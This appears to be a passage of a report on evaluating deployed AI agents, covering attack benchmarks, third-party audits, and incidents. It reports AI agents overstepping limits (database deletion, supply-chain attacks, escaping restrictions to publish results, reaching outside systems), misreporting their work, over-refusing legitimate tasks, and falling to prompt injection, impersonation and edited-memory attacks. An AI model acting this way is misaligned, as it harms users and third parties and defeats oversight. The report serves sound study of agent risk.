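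Kuang and colleagues defined nine ways for an attack to reach an agent, such as through a file or another agent, and five harmful effects, such as disclosing information or destroying part of a system. They wrote ten cases for each of the 45 combinations, 450 in total. In every case, the user asked for something harmless, and the attack was hidden in the material the agent worked with. They ran each case with each of three models in each of three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw), for 4,050 runs.

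Attacks succeeded in 58.8% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 49.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.4% with Claude Opus 5. Success rates differed by up to 54 percentage points between models, but by only up to 5 between harnesses.

Most of the gap between models comes from Opus 5, since the other two differ by less than 10 points. The average difference between harnesses understates the effect on DeepSeek, where attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time in Claude Code and 68.4% in Codex. The researchers had also switched off the approval prompts, which removed one way in which harnesses can differ.

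Kuang and colleagues attribute Opus 5's low attack success rate partly to the model's cyber-safety mechanisms, which often refused or interrupted risky operations. The drawback is that Opus 5 completed only 30% of users' legitimate tasks in OpenClaw and 27% in Codex, though it completed 73% in Claude Code. Opus 5 also has a serious weakness that is not visible in its average. Attacks that came from a network source and aimed to destroy part of the system succeeded in all ten cases with Opus 5 in Claude Code. Ten cases are too few for a precise rate, but a customer whose agent browses the web should not rely on the 4.4% figure.

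*OpenSkillRisk* also found that the harness had a small effect. It tested GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 in both Codex and Claude Code, and their rates of unsafe behaviour differed by only 2 and 3 percentage points between the harnesses. Within Codex, rates ranged from 19% to 39% across models.

Voroshilov's experiment had no attacker. An agent at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager had to send quarterly updates using a database of 415 invented contacts, only 14 of whom were eligible to receive them. One version of the agent's instructions stated that the updates were for existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. The other said only that the agent helps with "client communications and quarterly reporting". A simulated manager then sent six increasingly unhappy messages about how few people the agent had reached. None told it to contact anyone ineligible.

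The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs with the specific instructions and in 13 of 15 with the vague ones. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 400 such experiments. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, 131 of whom had no consent on record. The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the specific instructions, but that figure comes from a milder test with three messages.

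The agent widened its search beyond the eligible clients in every run, under both versions of the instructions. An evaluation that counted only emails would have found a problem in 4 of the 15 runs with specific instructions, but examining the searches as well would have revealed a problem in all 15.

The experiment supports the claim that deployment practice matters, but not the subtitle's claim about the model, because Voroshilov used the same model, deepseek-chat, for both sets of instructions. Two extra runs with GPT-4o also went wrong, but only with the vague instructions, so they don't show whether a different model would have made much difference. The study covers one invented firm. Voroshilov was the only judge of the breaches and has a commercial interest in advising companies on AI governance.

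| | *EvoRiskBench* | *Intent Drift at SME Scale* |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | Model and harness | The agent's instructions |
| What they kept the same | Tasks and attacks | Model, tools, data and the manager's messages |
| Source of the problem | Hostile instructions in the agent's material | Pressure from a manager |
| Runs in the main comparison | 4,050 | 30 |
| Range of failure rates | 4.4% to 58.8% across models | 27% to 87% across instructions |

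The results don't conflict, because Kuang and colleagues varied the model while Voroshilov varied the customer's instructions. Neither study could measure both effects. To compare them, someone would have to run several models with both specific and vague instructions under the same pressure.

Voroshilov points out that vendor evaluations usually specify the task precisely, while customers may describe it in a sentence. The retailer's support agent might pass every test when given a page of careful rules, then be deployed with only the instruction "help shoppers with their orders".

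### Finding faults before release

A failed test is often more informative than a passed one, because a repeated failure proves that the agent can fail in that way, while a run of successes only puts an upper bound on the failure rate.

In September 2026, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, earlier attempts at the challenges had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra could not reach a real network, because other models simulated the result of every tool call. It attacked simulated open-source projects that were not part of its assignment. These were supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that the intended target depends on.

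Astra was more likely to carry out such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The test doesn't predict how often Astra would exceed its assignment while answering support emails, because the challenges were hard enough to encourage workarounds. The comparison between the models is more useful because it gives a customer about to replace an older model with Astra good reason to check what the agent could do outside its task, especially if it can publish code or open accounts.

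Unclear limits may explain some of this behaviour. In the July tests, AISI told the agents which networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it didn't explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. OpenAI reports that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. The same kind of omission changed the result in Voroshilov's experiment.

Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved its next model in late September 2026 after internal testing, having planned to launch it in October. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users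 about its work.

The new model was also better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to train an agent that keeps going when it meets obstacles but stays within its limits. An agent that gives up at the first error message is little use to the retailer. But if the billing agent rejects a $300 refund, a very persistent support agent might split it into two payments of $150.

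A single customer would have struggled to find these faults, especially if the agent's reports were inaccurate. OpenAI found them without knowing anything about its customers' mailboxes or databases, because the faults were in the model and could have affected any customer that used it.

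## What third-party review covers and who must assess the customer's setup

OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra through its own testing. If it had instead released the model with a favourable test report, customers would have had to trust the company's account of the results. An outside reviewer can check such claims, but each kind of review examines only one stage between the developer and the customer. The retailer's permissions belong to the last stage, and most reviewers never see them.

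### Four kinds of review

The table compares the evidence that a retailer might collect before it connects an agent.

| Review | What it examines | What the reviewer can access | When the result applies | Does it cover the customer's permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test of a model | One version of a model, in a harness the tester chooses | The model, sometimes before release | To the version tested | No |
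| Audit of a developer's safety processes | How the developer trains, tests and monitors its models | Internal documents, systems and staff, within agreed limits | To the weeks or months of the audit | No |
| Security certification of a vendor | The vendor's security controls, or how it manages AI | The vendor's records, staff and systems | To a past date or period | No, though a SOC 2 report can list controls the customer must run |
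| Customer's questionnaire | Whatever the customer asks about | The vendor's answers and any documents it attaches | To the day the vendor answers | Only if the customer asks about its own setup |

AISI, CAISI and the non-profit METR test models, but their tests can't show how much money the retailer's agent can refund or whose records it can open.

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, argues that this misses risks that arise while the developer's own staff use the model. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo's business is external testing,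 so it has an interest in wider access, but its point about controls applies equally to those the customer sets up.

The vendor describes itself in a questionnaire, so a questionnaire isn't third-party review. It is the only one of the four that the retailer can adapt to its own setup, but standard questionnaires mostly cover matters such as encryption, staff screening and past breaches. The retailer would learn more by asking whether a refund limit in the product's settings still applies when the support agent sends a request to another agent, or whether the vendor will announce changes to tool descriptions.

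### Certificates and the controls left to the customer

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion, though it is often called a certification. It assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. If that period ended in June, the report provides no evidence about a connector the vendor launched in September.

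Some controls only work if the customer does its part. A SOC 2 report can list these as "complementary user entity controls", where the user entity is the customer. A typical example is that the customer must close the accounts of employees who leave. The vendor can require a password for every account, but it doesn't know who left the retailer last week. For the support agent, the list might require the retailer to:

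- decide which employees can add connectors
- give the agent's account only the permissions it needs
- withdraw credentials that are no longer in use
- check the logs that the vendor provides.

The auditor assumes that customers run these controls but doesn't check whether the retailer does. A retailer that reads only the auditor's opinion on the first pages could therefore rely on the vendor for a control that it was supposed to run itself. The auditor may make similar assumptions about the vendor's suppliers. If the vendor excludes the model's developer from the scope of the audit, the report lists the controls that the vendor expects the developer to run, but the auditor doesn't test them.

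ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Accredited auditors can certify that a company has suitable policies, responsibilities and procedures. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) call it the closest existing scheme to certification for AI, but point out that it does not cover how any particular agent behaves. A vendor with a sound procedure for recording faults could hold the certificate and still sell an agent that obeys every instruction planted in the text it reads.

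### What vendors publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agent products as of December 2025. For 25 of them, the companies disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 and could document it for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, all from companies that develop their own models.

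Security certificates were much more common. Twenty-five of the 30 products had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, a standard for information security. A customer comparing products would find plenty of evidence about how vendors protect their systems, but little about what their agents do. The gaps were largest for products that automate business work, the kind the retailer would buy. The researchers found no information for 66% of the safety entries on these products, compared with 44% for chat products.

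A missing entry doesn't prove that a vendor ran no tests. The researchers used public documents and didn't test the agents themselves, and some vendors share results only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The vendors had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies gave substantive comments. The figures describe products as they were in 2025, and some vendors may have published more since.

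HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products, shows why even a willing vendor can't assess every risk. Customers build their own Breeze agents by completing templates. HubSpot has SOC 2 documentation and reports that an outside firm tried to break into the product, though it doesn't publish the method or results. Actions need a person's approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when data changes can run without approval. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product, since HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use it and customers have no way to inspect the model.

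### How responsibility is divided

OpenAI's guide for corporate security teams divides responsibility according to who operates the agent. An enterprise-managed agent runs on customer-controlled infrastructure and sends data to a model provider for processing. A platform-managed agent runs on a provider's platform, in a harness the provider operates.

| Responsibility | Enterprise-managed agent | Platform-managed agent |
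|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Model provider | Model provider |
| Securing the environment the agent runs in | Customer | Mostly the platform's operator |
| Protecting stored credentials | Customer | The platform, if it stores them |
| Choosing the data and systems the agent can use | Customer | Customer |
| Deciding what authority the agent has | Customer | Customer |
| Deciding when a person must approve an action | Customer | Customer |

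The last three rows are the same in both columns. Paying a vendor to host the agent saves the retailer a lot of technical work, but the retailer still has to choose the agent's permissions and check that they work as intended.

A single task can involve both arrangements. For example, the vendor might host the support agent while the retailer runs the billing agent on its own servers. The vendor is then responsible for keeping other customers out of the retailer's mailbox, and the retailer is responsible for what its billing agent will pay. OpenAI likewise says that a connector the customer manages remains the customer's responsibility, even when a remote agent calls it.

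This division suits OpenAI, which sells both models and agents and would rather not be responsible for its customers' choices. It is still mostly reasonable, because only the retailer knows that a support agent shouldn't read payroll records. But the retailer can't inspect controls that the provider runs. OpenAI advises customers to find out what evidence the provider can supply about those controls. The retailer should ask before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another vendor.

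### Legal duties and voluntary pledges

The EU AI Act similarly separates providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must manage risks, document the system and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. In most high-risk areas, the provider can do this assessment itself. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

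These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

An agent that issues refunds for kettles is probably not a high-risk system. If the retailer used the same product to shortlist job applicants, it could even legally become the provider, because it would have changed the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Hsu and colleagues argue that even where the duties apply, the Act doesn't measure how reliably a deployed agent works. For example, it requires human oversight but has no scale for how independently an agent acts.

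US federal banking agencies issued new guidance on managing model risk in April 2026, but excluded generative and agentic AI from it. Banks must rely on their general risk management for these systems, and each bank can describe its agents in its own way.

The laboratories' pledges concern developers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The details have since changed. As recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, people familiar with the talks told Reuters in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it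 wanted to remove confidential information but didn't seek approval over the full text.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors. Their assignments are fairly specific:

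- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists training, evaluations and internal deployment as the stages it will examine.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them.
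- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Critics say this is much less than OpenAI promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge.

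Even full employee access at OpenAI would not cover the retailer's mailbox, refund limit or billing agent. The assessments could still help customers indirectly. If METR finds that OpenAI's monitoring misses a type of misbehaviour, every customer has a reason to watch for it.

### Making the deployment the unit of review

Hsu and colleagues propose reviewing each deployed agent instead of the model, product or company. Their Agent Reliability Profile is a structured record of one deployment's configuration at a given time, its operating environment and its responsible owner. The draft dates from September 2026. Michael Hsu, its first author, previously led the US agency that supervises national banks, and the co-authors include staff of MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

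A Profile makes a claim that a test could prove wrong, namely that the agent works reliably within limits on four axes:

- **Autonomy:** a tier from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where nobody approves individual actions and software blocks anything outside the limits.
- **Operating domain:** the task, data, customers and jurisdiction.
- **Actions:** which of 12 classes of action the agent may and may not take, from reading data to moving funds and creating other agents.
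- **Controls:** the safeguards around the agent, such as spending caps and restricted credentials.

The retailer might claim that its support agent works at T4 on emails about orders, and that it may read records, send replies and obtain refunds of up to $200. The claim would fail if the $200 limit were only a sentence in the agent's instructions, because T4 requires software to enforce the limits. The Profile must also cover what a second agent may do on the first one's behalf, so the reviewer would have to examine the billing agent and would probably find its $10,000 limit.

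The evidence for each axis has a level. At Level 1, the customer compiles the record from its documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the customer tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified outside assessor runs those tests there. The overall level is the lowest of the four:

**L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)**

Here L is the overall level, and the other terms are the levels for autonomy, operating domain, actions and controls. If an assessor had verified the retailer's limits on actions but the retailer had only written down the other three, the whole Profile would stay at Level 1, so vendors could not use one impressive test to make the other parts look better.

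Profiles also expire. The paper's two examples last one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Either the model upgrade or the shared drive would have led the retailer to retest the agent or narrow the claim.

The paper is a proposal and reports no trials. Hsu and colleagues don't yet know whether two banks would describe the same agent the same way, or how much a Profile costs to produce. Level 3 also needs rules on who qualifies as an assessor and how to handle conflicts of interest. The paper leaves these rules for later, although they largely determine how far an assessor's signature can be trusted.

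### Agents whose tasks nobody can list

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) question whether a review before deployment can work at all for general-purpose agents. Conventional risk assessment requires a full list of what a new system will do. Nobody can write that list for an agent that takes on whatever work an employee gives it and may respond differently to the same request. They argue that many agents never get beyond the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe.

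Companies usually respond by narrowing the agent's job until they can assess it. Reid and colleagues accept that this works for some tasks but think it wastes much of what a general-purpose agent could do. They suggest that the agent could instead submit each plan for approval, so that the company assesses the plan rather than everything the agent might do. Alternatively, the company could treat the agent like an apprentice and give it more freedom as evidence of good work builds up. They acknowledge that the apprentice comparison is flawed because nobody can discipline an AI system or hold it answerable. Some of the evidence would also lapse whenever the vendor upgraded the model.

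Profiles avoid part of the objection because they list classes of action instead of individual tasks. The retailer can forbid the agent from changing anyone's permissions without predicting every email. But the operating domain still has to be specific. Hsu and colleagues concede that one Profile for a whole platform, where employees create agents for any purpose, would be too broad to mean much. Their scheme marks an agent with undefined limits as "unprofiled". A risk committee can see from this label that it has a problem, but the agent is no easier to assess.

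Reid and colleagues also identify a case that the customer can't assess alone. If the retailer's support agent works with a delivery company's agent, neither company can inspect the other's agent, and two agents that are safe separately may fail when they interact. They recommend that the companies test the agents jointly in a shared environment. If that isn't possible, the retailer can build a stand-in for the delivery agent, but the result depends on how well the retailer guesses that agent's behaviour.

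### The cost of reviewing every deployment

The obvious objection to reviewing each deployment is the time it would take. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents on an internal platform. If each of them built one agent and each review took one working day, the reviews would take one person about 90 years.

They reply that much of the evidence can be shared. Several customers can use the same vendor test as an input to their own Profiles, although each must still assess its own combination of tools and permissions. Suppose, using invented prices, that a thorough test of the support product costs $50,000, a check of one customer's setup costs $2,000, and the vendor has 500 customers. Splitting the cost of the product test equally would reduce each customer's total from $52,000 to $2,100.

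Sharing removes 96% of the cost in this example, but almost all of the remaining $2,100 is for the local check. Repeating that check monthly would cost the retailer about $24,000 a year. Enforcing the refund limit in software saved the retailer $98 a day in the earlier calculation of expected harm, or about $36,000 a year, so the reviews would pay for themselves if they led the retailer to fix the limit and keep it working. A shop with 50 emails a day instead of 1,000 would save less than $1,800 a year, too little to justify monthly reviews on those grounds. It could still send its billing agent one $300 refund request and check whether the software rejects it.

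Hsu and colleagues propose a shared baseline for large platforms. An assessor would verify once that the platform's software prevents any agent on it from exceeding certain limits. Each agent's Profile could then refer to that result, and the platform could fill in most of the Level 1 record automatically. This would make BNY's problem manageable, but one flaw in the platform would invalidate the Profile of every agent that relies on it.

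The baseline also requires a closed list of approved tools, with a record of each version. A bank that runs its own platform can enforce such a list, but a product that lets any employee add an outside connector can't meet the requirement unless the customer turns that feature off.

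## Failures in deployed agents and whether earlier tests could have found them

Failures that have already happened give some idea of what a local check is worth. For each case, three kinds of test are worth comparing:

- a model test, in which the developer or an outside tester runs the model with made-up tools and data
- a product test, in which the vendor runs its finished product on a sample account
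- a test in the customer's setup, with the customer's own connections, credentials and instructions.

It is easy to design a test once you know the failure. When we say that a test could have found a fault, we mean only that the test had access to everything that caused the fault, not that anyone would have thought to run it.

### *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of live agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, long-term memory and access to a Discord chat server. It could run any command on its machine, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite its own instructions. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the model Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) used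 Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had an owner who controlled it, but other people could write to it too.

The paper describes eleven cases, the last of which occurred after the two weeks ended. Four of them show different ways such failures arise.

**The mailbox reset.** A researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash then revealed that the secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. Nobody had set up a tool for deleting email, but she kept pressing, and Ash eventually suggested resetting its whole email account. She approved this twice. Ash wiped the email setup on its machine and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. He had to reinstall the email software, which had taken a long time to set up.

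The tool's absence was specific to this installation, so only a test there could have revealed the exact failure. A test of the model could still have found the general tendency by removing a tool that the task needs, repeatedly asking for the task, and checking whether the agent destroys something instead.

The researchers had planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in a mailbox that Jarvis managed for a fictional owner. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. But when a researcher claimed to be working with the owner on an urgent project and asked for the full emails, Jarvis sent them with nothing removed. In a similar conversation, Ash gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine more messages that didn't concern him.

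A model test could have found this failure, since reproducing it requires only a mock mailbox and a plausible stranger. But the test would have had to include both requests, because the model would have passed if asked only for the Social Security number.

**Owner impersonation.** A researcher changed his Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash saw that his permanent user ID didn't match the owner's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted him as its owner. He got it to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and instructions, and to give him administrative access.

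A product test could have found this if it covered more than one channel. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, so even a fairly persistent tester might have concluded that the agent was safe. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, but they call this a partial fix that works only on Discord.

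A researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a constitution for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. He later added a list of banned members and "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. When he reminded Ash to check the constitution, it tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server when he asked it to enforce the bans, and it shared the link with another agent without being asked.

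Because the constitution was harmless on the first day, a product test would have to run over several sessions and change it between them to find this fault. The retailer's edited tool description raised the same problem, except that the person editing it was hostile.

Some of the other cases involved no deception. A researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they kept talking for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), but one of them also set up a scheduled task to check for new messages indefinitely. Quinn's answers about Hong Kong politics repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error", which the researchers attribute to the company that provides Quinn's model. A test of the model could have found that fault too, but probably only if the tester had asked about politics.

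### The attacks that failed

Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which an attack failed or an agent became more cautious.

| What the researcher did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hid instructions in encoded text, images and fake system commands, partly to spread them to other agents | The agent recognised the instructions and refused, including in more than 14 variations using fake authority tags |
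| Asked for an email with a forged sender, as a technical challenge | The agent refused, even when told that it was a harmless experiment |
| Asked Jarvis to change a bank account number in the mail server's stored data | Jarvis refused, although it shared storage with the server |
| Emailed Doug and Mira as their "real" owner and claimed that an impostor controlled his accounts | Both refused |
| Asked Doug and Mira to move a file | Doug refused and Mira complied, but Doug later warned Mira, which then decided to refuse such requests |

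The agents mostly resisted requests that looked like attacks. They did worse with ordinary requests from people who had no right to make them, and a test built around obvious attacks would not include such requests. One agent, Jarvis, sent its owner's bank details to a researcher, then refused to alter an email for the same researcher.

One of the successes was also weaker than it looked. Doug and Mira checked the claim about the stolen accounts by asking their owner on Discord. He confirmed his identity, but a thief who controlled the account would have done the same.

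The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate failure rates. They left out some unsuccessful attempts, and participants changed their approach until something worked, so the eleven cases and five failed attempts can't be read as a 69% failure rate. The agents also had far more freedom than a cautious customer would grant, and they ran on an early version of OpenClaw in which scheduled tasks often failed to run.

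### The database deletion at Replit

In July 2025, Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests, deleted a customer's live database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He was testing the product and describing his progress on social media. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

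Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. SaaStr's own account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent had direct access to the live data while it worked on the software. After some queries came back empty, it ran commands that wiped the database. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the earlier version, and he recovered the data himself.

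The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of an error whether or not it is true. The agent's access to live data is better documented. SaaStr wrote that it had never expected the development and live versions to use the same database, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted live data.

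A product test could have shown, before any customer used the agent, that changes made in development reached live data. The vendor could have created a sample app with a live database, made a change in a development session, and checked whether the live data changed. The result wouldn't depend on the model's judgement, so one run would be enough. Lemkin could have run the same test with one dummy record, if he had known to doubt that development and live data were separate. A model test might have shown how often the agent ignored a freeze, but even a low rate would have been a poor reason to leave the agent with access to live data.

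On 20 July, Masad promised to separate the development and live databases automatically, TechTarget reported. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions use the development database, and changes there don't directly modify live data. The company also improved its system for restoring earlier versions and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The harm depended heavily on recovery. PocketOS, whose agent had deleted the backups along with the database, needed more than two days to recover. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, report that the company had to rely partly on a three-month-old backup and permanently lost some recent data. To find out whether its backups would survive, PocketOS would have had to simulate a deletion and then try to restore them. It could not have learned this from a model test or a product test.

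### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

Customers can also lose data through an agent that never misbehaves. Salesloft's Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

In August 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers had used stolen Drift tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers searched the exported records for passwords and cloud keys that would let them into other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft later said that the attackers had entered its GitHub account months earlier, then reached Drift's cloud environment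 and stolen the tokens.

The attackers used the stolen tokens directly, without needing to trick a model, and the same theft would have worked against a conventional program with the same connections. Testing how Drift answered visitors could not have revealed the danger. An audit of Salesloft's security might have found the weakness, though beforehand an auditor could only have judged how likely a break-in was.

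A customer could have tested how much data a theft from Salesloft's systems would expose, though it couldn't have tested for the theft itself. It would have used Drift's permissions to try to export everything they allowed. If a chat agent for sales leads could read old support tickets with passwords in them, the customer could have fixed that itself. The export would have to run on the customer's own Salesforce account, because a demonstration account wouldn't contain those tickets.

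### The credentials file reported by NordLayer

NordLayer, which sells network security products, reported a less visible failure at a company it did not name. The only evidence is NordLayer's own account, which TechRadar relayed in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*. NordLayer's monitoring product observed the sessions, so the story also advertises that product.

A quality assurance engineer asked a coding agent to review proposed code changes. The project's instructions were to get an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service, from a settings file. The same file contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The agent read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time its contents went to an outside AI service. In a fresh copy of the project without the file,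 the agent instead retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords.

The agent eventually wrote that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them. TechRadar doesn't report that anyone misused the passwords, so the known harm is the exposure and the work of changing them.

Only a test in the customer's setup could have shown that these passwords would leave the company. In a simple test, the engineer could have put a fake password in the file, run one review, and checked whether the password appeared in the text sent to the AI service. A model test could have shown whether the agent tends to read a whole file when it needs one line, but the tester would have had no reason to know what this company kept in that file.

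In a second incident that NordLayer describes, the company's MCP connection appeared to block an agent from internal documentation. An employee asked whether a separate access token would work, and the agent confirmed that it did. A product test of the MCP connection would have passed, because the block on that route worked. To find the gap, the company would have had to test every access route its employees could set up.

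### The gym's waiting list

An agent can harm people who have no connection with it. A note from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that a gym customer had asked to book classes. According to the ABC News report on which the note relies, the assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to book classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that person back.

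The user had presumably lent the assistant an ordinary gym account. That account should not have allowed it to change somebody else's place in the queue, so a test of the gym's booking system could have found the fault. The assistant's vendor could have tested whether the assistant would do this on a mock booking site with a badly enforced rule. The user was in the worst position to test, because any trial on the real site could have had the same effect on the same stranger.

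The Directorate treats the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which a system meets the stated goal in a way its user didn't intend. It advises organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures the company found during limited internal use of a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their environment, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around the restriction. OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

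In one example, OpenAI staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules asked participants to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, got past the restrictions on its access to the outside world, and published its method. Although the harm was small, OpenAI couldn't undo the disclosure. It quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record-breaking entries.

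The model took about an hour to find a way out. A test that ended after half an hour would have shown it staying within its limits. Earlier models gave up on this part of the task. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that some sequences of individually acceptable-looking actions led to an outcome nobody would have approved. Its existing evaluations had missed these behaviours.

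A model test could have found these failures if it had run long enough and contained obstacles worth getting around. OpenAI later built such tests from the incidents and reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is good evidence that the older tests were too short, but it doesn't show that the new ones will catch a different kind of failure.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of whole sessions and replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no figures. In one missed action, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments. The attempt failed, but a customer whose agent tried to open other employees' files might consider that more serious.

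OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that a developer should start with limited, monitored use. The case supports this, since the company caught the problem while few people had access. But the conclusion also suits a company that wants to deploy models before it knows all their faults. The lesson for the retailer is that task length matters. If the vendor tested the support agent on five-minute tasks, the results give little evidence of how the agent will behave when the retailer leaves it to work through a weekend's backlog.

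### Agents that reached outside systems during tests

In several 2026 incidents, laboratories' agents reached external systems while the laboratories or their testers were evaluating them, as in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests. These cases should be considered separately from the others because no customer had connected the agents to its systems and the affected organisations had given them no permissions. The tests failed to contain the agents, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary work.

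Organisations may not notice when an AI agent accesses their systems, so a lack of complaints does not show that no access occurred. On 15 October 2026, CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, issued an advisory about incidents in which AI developers' agents had reached live systems in India. The Indian Express reported that none of the affected organisations had detected the access. The developers discovered every case in internal reviews and then told CERT-In.

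CERT-In relied on voluntary disclosures by developers, which may exaggerate the pattern. An organisation that noticed and blocked an intruder without knowing it was an AI agent might never have been counted. But the organisations in the advisory had seen no sign of a problem, and they would have been wrong to take that as evidence of safety.

### What incident reports cannot show

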